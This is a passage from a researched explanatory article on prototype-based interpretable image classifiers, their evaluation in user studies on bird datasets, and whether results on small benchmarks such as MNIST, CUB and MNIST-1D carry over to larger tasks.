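| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | 75.7% |

Prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and raised it for the two VGG networks. Using full photographs instead of cropped ones lowered accuracy by another four to six points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% on cropped photographs and 80.8% on full ones, but a user would then have to check 30 prototypes per species. Cropping leaves some background around the bird, and a few prototypes matched it. Chen and colleagues could remove these automatically, because the training patches most similar to them came from several species.

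Later versions mostly change what a prototype can represent. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), Gen-ProtoPNet lets a prototype cover several neighbouring cells, and XProtoNet allows regions of varying size and position. NP-ProtoPNet instead fixes the last layer and uses evidence against a species.

### Similarities that people do not see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and tested whether the models' similarities match human ones. They took photographs in which the model had matched a head prototype to the bird's head, then used projected gradient descent to move the match elsewhere, changing the relevant patches by at most 8/255 per pixel. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's belly with a higher score than the head had received before. The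 picture looked the same to a person, and the model still named the correct species.

The second experiment is more relevant in practice because ordinary photographs don't contain perturbations designed to mislead a model. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. The faint traces of compression gave the models a shortcut for narrowing the choice to half the species. When the trained models were tested on uncompressed photographs of the first 100 species, similarity scores fell significantly, and accuracy also fell.

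A person would hardly notice the difference between the two versions. The explanation still showed matching bird parts and did not indicate that compression had contributed to the score. A similar problem could occur in any collection that combines images from different sources. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate.

The score also doesn't show which visible property matters. Elhadri and colleagues point out that two patches might be similar in colour, shape or both. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a further explanation to each prototype. A vision-language model could also describe the patch in words, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that its description may not match what the prototype model used.

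### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Deletion tests are hard to apply to whole body parts in photographs, so *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Some training images have parts missing, so deleting a beak, for example, does not produce a kind of image absent from training.

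The explanations receive three scores, each from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction and whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant ones. Correctness measures whether the explanation ranks the parts by how much removing each one lowers the model's score. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. An uninformative explanation would score about 0.5 on correctness and contrastivity.

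| Explanation and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (its own heatmap) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

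BagNet, which classifies from small patches, had the highest mean of all 24 combinations. ProtoPNet had the lowest mean among those with all three scores. Correctness is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so ProtoPNet's 0.24 means a correlation of −0.52. The parts its explanations rated as more important tended to matter less when Hesse and colleagues removed them. To calculate this, they had to convert rectangles into a number for each part, and they acknowledge there may be no single correct way to do so. They advise caution in comparing different types of explanation.

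Their direct check of the patches doesn't need that conversion. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched in test images, only 510 contained a part that was also in the prototype, and 263 contained no part. Another 185 contained four or five parts, so they could easily share one with the prototype. If all 185 were among the 510, only 325 patches with fewer parts shared one with their prototype.

FunnyBirds may be unusually hard for ProtoPNet. Its birds have only four kinds of beak, so many species share each one, and ProtoPNet's training objective penalizes prototypes that also fit other species. This penalty could favour patches that contain several parts. Hesse and colleagues also kept the training settings from the original paper, and ProtoPNet's accuracy was 94%, the lowest of the networks they tested. But closely related birds in CUB also share most of their parts, so the problem probably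 isn't limited to artificial birds.

### Whether explanations reveal wrong predictions

An imperfect explanation could still help people notice mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It compared ProtoPNet with two heatmap methods and with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The workers were not given species names, and few were likely to know the birds, so they had to rely on the explanations.

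In one task, workers judged whether a single prediction was right. In the other, they compared explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, which they had a 25% chance of doing by guessing. The table shows the results on CUB. The last row covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
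| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct species picked out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since people believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were correct, people would judge 59.8% of them correctly, compared with 52.6% with Grad-CAM and 50% by guessing.

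Grad-CAM's high score in the last row is less useful than it looks. On photographs the model had misclassified, people picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time but identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps seem to help people identify the model's answer more than judge whether it is right. Kim and colleagues did not run this comparison for the prototype models.

They also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between human ratings and model scores was 0.06, practically zero. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker for ProtoPNet. Agreement would have produced a negative correlation there, presumably because rank 1 was the best match, and the two studies found −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was significant, but the reported p-values fit a calculation on just ten points. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.6 would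 not be significant, so the result is compatible with moderate agreement.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the similarity scores, grouping prototypes by species and asking for detailed ratings of vague qualities. Workers therefore judged the patches without some of the information the model combines. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights. The objection to detailed ratings also matters less for the task of picking one species out of four.

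People valued explanations even though they had trouble using them. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task such as naming birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 points of accuracy, which is well below both thresholds.

### People and classifiers working together

Someone using a bird classifier would normally see the predicted name and a confidence score as well. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) showed participants both and asked whether the prediction was right. After a short qualifying test, 355 people judged 30 CUB photographs each, and another 354 did the same for ImageNet. About 60 people used each type of explanation.

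One classifier, kNN, labels a photograph using its 20 nearest neighbours among the training photographs. Two others, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, re-rank 50 similar photographs by comparing five pairs of patches, which their explanations mark with boxes. Unlike ProtoPNet, they compare a new photograph directly with the training photographs instead of learning a fixed set of prototypes.

| Explanation | CUB: all judgements correct | CUB: right predictions accepted | CUB: wrong predictions rejected | ImageNet: all judgements correct |
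|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet-50) | 65.5% | 89.9% | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Similar photographs (kNN) | 64.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 75.8% |
| Matching patches (EMD-Corr) | 67.6% | 84.9% | 50.3% | 78.9% |
| Matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% | 77.2% |

On CUB, matching patches helped people reject wrong predictions, while similar whole photographs made them too trusting. On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation. Each group judged a different classifier's answers on different images, so part of these differences may come from the images. Comparing CHM-Corr with and without its boxes is better because the rest of the explanation was the same. The boxes raised people's accuracy on CUB from 65.7% to 69.7%.

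Half of the predictions in the study were wrong, so catching errors mattered more than it would in normal use. If the classifier were right 85% of the time and people behaved as they did in the study, they would judge 82.6% of predictions correctly without an explanation and 81.1% with CHM-Corr, compared with 85% if they accepted every prediction. They would do better with CHM-Corr than without an explanation only if more than about 24% of the predictions were wrong.

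Nguyen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a team in which the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest. On ImageNet, this improved on the classifier alone by an average of 2.1 points, but the gain was as large without explanations (2.52) as with CHM-Corr (2.53). On CUB, the change ranged from −0.74 to +0.77 points and averaged 0.02. Nguyen and colleagues claim that teams can outperform both people and the classifier working alone on both datasets, but the evidence for this on CUB is weak.

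### Lay judges and users of a bird app

Studies with lay people and unfamiliar birds isolate what the explanation contributes. If people who can't identify the birds also can't spot the model's errors, the explanation alone doesn't give them enough information to do so. But these studies can't estimate how well an expert would do. An experienced birdwatcher might notice that a matched wing lacks the bar that separates two species, and reject a prediction that lay people find convincing. Or the expert might already recognize the bird and gain nothing from the explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would involve experts or users of a real application.

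In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven knew little about birds, six had moderate knowledge and seven were experienced or did bird-related work. In each hour-long interview, participants saw three real identifications by the app, two of them wrong, with mock-up explanations that used heatmaps, similar photographs, concepts and prototypes.

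Most users were curious about how the app worked, but not enough to make much effort to find out. They wanted practical information, such as how confident the app was and when it tended to fail. Fourteen hoped explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app, while seven planned to use them to decide when to trust it. Some also wanted to learn how to take better photographs for the app. One user questioned the value of heatmaps and similar photographs because neither showed what to do differently next time.

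Users preferred concept and prototype explanations because they resembled the way people explain an identification. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's models and designed the explanations themselves, so users were judging well-made comparisons of parts, which a real model may not produce. One user said they would trust the app less if it matched two patches that didn't look alike. In *FunnyBirds*, about half of ProtoPNet's matches were between patches with no part in common.

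### From birds to medical images

Prototype models can be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on medical data. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports 87.27% accuracy for Gen-ProtoPNet and 88.54% for the baseline on one task. The gap is about the same as on CUB, but these accuracy figures don't show whether doctors can rely on the explanations.

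Hoffmann and colleagues are more worried about medical images than about birds. It is easy to notice when a model matches a head to a belly, but a comparable mistake in a scan is much harder to recognize. They suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could affect prototypes as JPEG compression did, though they didn't test this. PIP-Net's prototypes did reveal its shortcut for skin lesions, but that shortcut was a coloured patch with a clear outline. A prototype that depends on compression can look sensible because compression has no visible outline to give it away.

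Finding even an obvious shortcut by inspecting prototypes can take a long time. For a user study, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added confounding patches to CUB training photographs and chose a ProtoPNet that had clearly overfitted to them. The researchers judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes to be clearly confounded and expected users to remove those. Checking all 1,509 at five seconds each would take more than two hours. The 27 include only prototypes focused entirely on an added patch, so a model could also rely on the patches in less visible ways.

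### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often include user studies, but many test something easier than whether people can catch errors. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that seems to combine different parts. Eighteen people tested it on CUB, and 36 others tested it on cars and pets. They decided whether a prototype was inconsistent, chose how to split it, and then judged whether the result was better. People may tend to approve a change they have just requested, and the study focused on the most inconsistent prototypes, which are the easiest to improve.

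*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to already trained networks, measured users' agreement with right and wrong predictions separately. It reports that users recognized correct predictions significantly better than chance on both ImageNet and CUB. This result alone is only mildly encouraging, because people in *HIVE* also believed most correct predictions but accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

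In one task of *ProDG* (2026), people chose between an explanation based on the model's highest-scoring classes and one based on random classes. Their accuracy was significantly above chance on ImageNet. A random bird species is rarely a close lookalike, so the same task with birds would be much easier than telling two tern species apart.

*DisParQ* (2026) recruited 120 people to compare its prototypes with those of two other methods, including PIP-Net. Participants judged whether the patches for a prototype consistently showed the same part, and tried to find the matching part themselves. The study used three questionnaires, each with its own prototypes from CUB, a car dataset and PartImageNet. Only seven prototypes per method came from CUB, so the results for birds depend heavily on which seven were sampled, however many people rated them.

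## When results on small benchmarks carry over

Several methods in the previous sections looked good on MNIST or CUB because of some property of the images. One could respond by giving little weight to results at this scale, and Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, comes close to that view. He points out that researchers have demonstrated many interpretability tools only on small networks, such as ones that read MNIST digits. These networks have few practical uses, and a simpler program that people can read directly could often replace them. Casper accepts that small experiments usually have to come before large ones, but he thinks they have little direct value without a realistic path to larger systems.

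Casper argues that toy tasks differ from real ones in more than size. People use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. For a toy task, the researcher already knows a program that would work, so it is easy to guess what the network is doing and then check. With a large system, making that guess is the hard part. Researchers also choose their own toy tasks and may pick ones that suit their tools. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.

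A reader of that post replied that toy problems are open to more people, take fewer resources and let researchers solve one part of a difficulty at a time, discarding whatever doesn't scale. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares MNIST to the fruit fly. Geneticists learned a great deal from flies, peas and moulds before anyone sequenced the human genome. A strong MNIST classifier takes less than a minute to train.

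The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks aren't useful. He objects that too much of the field is toy work and that it has produced too few competitive tools. The comparison with flies is also limited, because flies and people inherited many of the same genes from common ancestors, which gives researchers a reason in advance to expect some findings to carry over. A researcher who tests a method on MNIST has to supply such a reason. There wasn't a good one for adversarial training, since photographs lack the nearly black and white pixels that made the defence work on MNIST.

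### Recovering the rule behind an MNIST network

In February 2023, Casper set a challenge in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its neurons and weights. He wanted a task that entrants had not chosen themselves. He made up a rule that labels about half the MNIST images 0 and the rest 1, trained a small convolutional network on those labels, and published the network without the rule. The network's output matched the rule on 95.58% of the test images. Entrants had to work out the rule and explain, with evidence, how the network computed it. As a hint, Casper gave them one MNIST image, a handwritten 1.

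Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, looked at the 200 neurons just before the output. They plotted the images along the two directions in which these neurons' values varied most, and the points formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 were near the corner, and those it labelled 1 lay along the arms. One arm contained images that resembled the hint, and the other contained images closer to its negative. They proposed this rule:

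S = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

Here xᵢ is a pixel of the image and cᵢ is the corresponding pixel of the hint. The label is 0 if S is in a middle range and 1 otherwise. This rule matched the network's answer for 96.2% of the images.

Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance, D = Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ|. Images at a medium distance from the hint were labelled 0, and those very near or very far were labelled 1. The two rules look different but are almost the same. If c is 0 or 1, then |x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½), and adding this up over all pixels gives

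D = N − 2S

where N is the number of white pixels in the hint. A middle range of S is therefore also a middle range of D, apart from small differences due to the hint's grey pixels. The remaining disagreement with the network is no reason to doubt the solution, because even the exact rule disagrees with the network on 4.4% of the test images.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism. They identified 48 neurons that detect similarity to the hint and 31 that detect similarity to its negative, and claimed that the other 121 do nothing. When they held the 31 neurons at their lowest values, the network's accuracy on images resembling the negative fell to chance. Doing the same to the 48 barely changed its accuracy on those images. In a stricter test, causal scrubbing, they replaced each neuron's value with its value on a different image that should have the same effect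 if their account was right. 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but also "completely toy". He regretted giving the hint, because someone else found the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. The rule may also have been unusually easy to find inside a network. D is close to a weighted sum of the pixels, so a network needs only one group of neurons for high values and another for low ones.

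The same team's work on a second challenge supports this. Casper trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to sort pairs of numbers into two classes by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the model worked but did not recover the rule, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the model. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. He concluded that the model had learned to interpolate between nearby examples instead of applying anything like his rule, and that this should lower expectations for explaining larger models.

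He then planned a competition using ImageNet networks that contained trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. With the best existing method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Casper and Heimersheim both contributed to a later review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which finds that many problems must be solved before the field can deliver most of its practical benefits.

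### How much a pass or a failure should change our minds

We can make the dispute over toy problems more precise with some invented numbers. Suppose 30% of newly proposed methods are sound, in the sense that they would also work on the larger problems people care about. A sound method passes a test on MNIST 99% of the time, and an unsound one passes 80% of the time, because the test is easy. After a pass, the probability that the method is sound is

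0.30 × 0.99 / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.297 / 0.857 = 35%

After a failure, the probability is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.140), or 2%. A failure therefore brings the estimate close to zero, whereas a pass hardly changes it. The table compares this test with a harder one.

| | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
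| Easy test | 99% | 80% | 35% | 2% |
| Harder test | 70% | 10% | 75% | 13% |

Casper is therefore right that success on MNIST is weak evidence, but a test on MNIST can still be worth running. Out of 100 new methods, the test would eliminate 14 of the 70 unsound ones, and it would eliminate a sound one less than a third of the time. That saves 14 expensive experiments at almost no cost. The other 56 unsound methods would pass and could be reported as successes.

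Passing several easy tests helps only if the results are independent. Four independent passes would raise the probability from 30% to 50%. But if an unsound method passes on MNIST because the background is black, it will probably pass on every dataset with a black background, so the later passes add little. A harder test has to be one that an unsound method would fail because of its fault. SUB, which gives a familiar bird one unfamiliar attribute, is an attempt at such a test for concept models.

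The calculation also depends on sound methods almost never failing on MNIST. That may not hold for a method that needs features a network learns only from large collections of photographs. If sound methods passed only 80% of the time, the same rate as unsound ones, we would learn nothing from a pass or a failure.

### New images of the same kind

Researchers often want to know only which of two methods is better, and that can carry over even when the scores don't. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by collecting 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, following the original labelling instructions. Existing classifiers were run on both the old and the new images. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracies, shows how much the error rate grew.

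| Dataset and classifier | Original images | New images | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 |
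| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 |

Every classifier did worse, but the order hardly changed. Among the 15 classifiers in Recht and colleagues' main table, none moved more than three places. A straight line describes the relation well. On CIFAR-10 it is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

with both accuracies in per cent, so an improvement of one point on the old images corresponds to about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet the slope is 1.11.

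Recht and colleagues think accuracy dropped because the new images are a little harder, not because of years of tuning on the same test images. If tuning were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they had benefited from it most, but they lost the fewest points on CIFAR-10. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy on ImageNet returned almost to its original level. They also describe the better networks as more robust, but that depends on the measure, because those networks' error rates grew by the largest factor.

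This agrees with the results for QMNIST, where the recovered digits also raised error rates but barely changed the ranking. Reducing the number of training images doesn't seem to change rankings much either. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) compared architectures trained on subsets of MNIST, its extension EMNIST, and ImageNet, some with only a few examples per class. The architectures kept their order as the training set grew, within the uncertainty of the measurements. A small sample of the right kind of image can therefore be enough to choose between two architectures.

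### New kinds of image

Rankings are much less stable across different kinds of image. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) generated 500 convolutional architectures at random and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They measured whether the architectures with the lowest errors on ImageNet also had the lowest errors on the other eight.

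Performance on ImageNet correlated strongly with performance on photographs of 291 insect species, and moderately with performance on coral reefs, skin lesions and CIFAR-100. The correlation was strongly negative for aerial power lines and natural scenes, so architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly on those two. There was no relation for a dataset of cracks in concrete, because almost every architecture had an error rate below 0.5% on it. MNIST would probably have the same problem.

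The number of classes had a surprisingly large effect on whether results carried over. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, but results on CIFAR-100 correlated moderately with those on ImageNet, while results on CIFAR-10 correlated slightly negatively. To test the effect directly, Tuggener and colleagues deleted classes from ImageNet. With 100 classes left, the architectures ranked almost as they did on the full dataset, but with only two, the rankings were practically unrelated to the full ones. CUB, with 200 species, may therefore be a better guide to architectures than MNIST. Waterbirds has only two classes, so architectures might rank differently on it than on CUB, even though both show the same birds.

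All 500 networks needed about the same amount of computation and trained only briefly. Recht and colleagues' classifiers covered a decade of progress and differed much more in quality, which makes a ranking easier to preserve. How the networks differ may matter too. In *NATS-Bench* (2020), architectures that differed in how their layers were connected ranked fairly consistently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, but the rankings of architectures that differed in layer size changed considerably between datasets.

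Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained them further on six datasets collected for specific practical tasks. The table shows the gain on each dataset associated with ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy, for networks that already scored above 70% on ImageNet. Gains are in points on each dataset's own measure, which runs from 0 to 100.

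| Task | Gain per ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.0 |

A small gain could also mean that the task has no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues give MNIST as an example, because even a mediocre ImageNet network reaches 99% on it. The eye damage task did have room, since the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, using extra data and a combination of models. Changes to the training data helped more on this task than a better architecture. With more training images, larger inputs and more varied distortions of the photographs, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the larger ResNet-152 got 0.890.

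*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found that better ImageNet models consistently did better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues later found that all 12 had been gathered from the web, often by searching Flickr for keywords. CUB's photographs also came from Flickr searches, so improvements on CUB might carry over to other collections of web photographs but do little for microscope or satellite images. ImageNet has over a million images, so a benchmark doesn't have to be small to have this problem.

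Ranking methods reliably can take many datasets. *HARENA* (2026) compared networks that recognize human activities, such as walking, from motion-sensor data. Across 29 datasets, eight architectures came first at least once. The study then repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of datasets and ranked the 17 strongest architectures by their average score on each group. With five datasets per group, about one pair of architectures in four was in the opposite order in the two rankings. With 14 per group, it was still one in six. Sensor readings aren't images, so these proportions may not apply to vision, but they are a reason not to rank methods on MNIST and CUB alone.

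Most of this evidence concerns the accuracy of architectures. Explanation methods and methods for removing shortcuts could behave differently, but methods that did well on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST have had discouragingly mixed results elsewhere.

### Ideas first shown on digits

Defenders of MNIST can point to ideas that started there and later became standard. Greydanus lists five:

- dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting
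- Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's parameters
- convolutional networks
- generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones
- variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and can generate new ones

The 1989 convolutional network on his list predates MNIST by about five years. But its task, reading digits from postal codes, was also small, so the example still supports his main point.

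Capsule networks did not scale in the same way. In 2017, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented a version that misread only 0.25% of MNIST's test digits. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and slant. Capsules for parts predict the properties of whole objects and send their output mainly to the object capsules on which their predictions agree. This suits digits, which consist of a few strokes on an empty background. On CIFAR-10, seven such networks combined still misclassified 10.6% of test images, and capsules have not displaced convolutional networks or transformers on large collections of photographs. One plausible reason is that a capsule network models everything in the image, which is harder when the background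 is cluttered.

Greydanus used a small dataset to learn an activation function, the formula that determines a neuron's output from its total input. The learned function clearly beat the usual ones on that dataset but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He suspects that learning the function on larger models would improve it.

Lists like these can't show how often success on digits carries over. Suppose 1,000 ideas worked on MNIST and 20 of them later became important. A list of those 20 would look impressive, although the success rate was only 2%. The failures are hard to count because most people forget them. Capsule networks are an exception, partly because a famous researcher proposed them. Such lists also leave out ideas that failed on MNIST but would have worked on a larger scale, since few people would have tried them again. Because MNIST was the usual first test for years,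 a good idea could appear there first even if MNIST didn't help anyone recognize it.

### What Fashion-MNIST and MNIST-1D change

Researchers have proposed replacements for MNIST that also need little compute. Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing, is harder than MNIST, so differences between methods are easier to see. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes about 700 errors on its 10,000 test images, compared with 30 for a good classifier on MNIST.

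Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, note that Fashion-MNIST is otherwise similar to MNIST in size and structure. Each image still shows one centred grey object on a black background, so a heatmap method that multiplies the gradient by the input will still produce a neat outline of a shirt. The dataset also can't be used to test whether a classifier relies on colour or scenery. It does remove part of the problem for adversarial robustness, since clothing has too many grey pixels for rounding to work well.

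MNIST-1D, which Greydanus introduced in 2020, replaces MNIST's images with short one-dimensional signals. A program starts from a 12-point template for each digit, which looks roughly like the digit when plotted. It adds 36 to 60 points, shifts the pattern by a random amount, rescales and tilts it, adds noise and reduces the result to 40 numbers. The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The last column shows accuracy after the 40 numbers in every signal are rearranged in the same random order.

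| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Recurrent network (GRU), which reads the numbers in sequence | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Practised human | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

Three types of network that score almost the same on MNIST get very different scores here. The last column helps explain why. Rearranging the numbers makes no difference to a linear or fully connected classifier, which has a separate weight for each position. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring numbers belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. When that assumption is false, it loses 38 points and does worse than the fully connected network. Toy datasets are good for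 this kind of comparison because researchers can change one property and keep everything else the same.

Random shifts also fix MNIST's centring problem, and a program can generate as many new examples as a researcher needs. Extra examples are useful because the test set has only 1,000. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is 0.75 points, so the convolutional network's two-point gap to the human could be chance. Greydanus and Kobak (2024), in *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, still recommend the dataset as a low-compute way to study how deep learning works.

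The task may not stay difficult for long. Beebe and colleagues trained newer types of convolutional network on it, and the best ones matched or exceeded the human score. Two reached nearly perfect accuracy after 2,000 training steps. Researchers could add noise to make the task harder, but scores from different versions would not be comparable.

MNIST-1D also has less natural variety than MNIST. Every 3 comes from the same template, whereas the 3s in MNIST come from hundreds of people, some of whom write them oddly. A model can do well on MNIST-1D by learning to undo the few distortions its program applies. The signals also have no background, camera or annotator, so researchers can't use them to find the shortcuts that these introduce into photo datasets.
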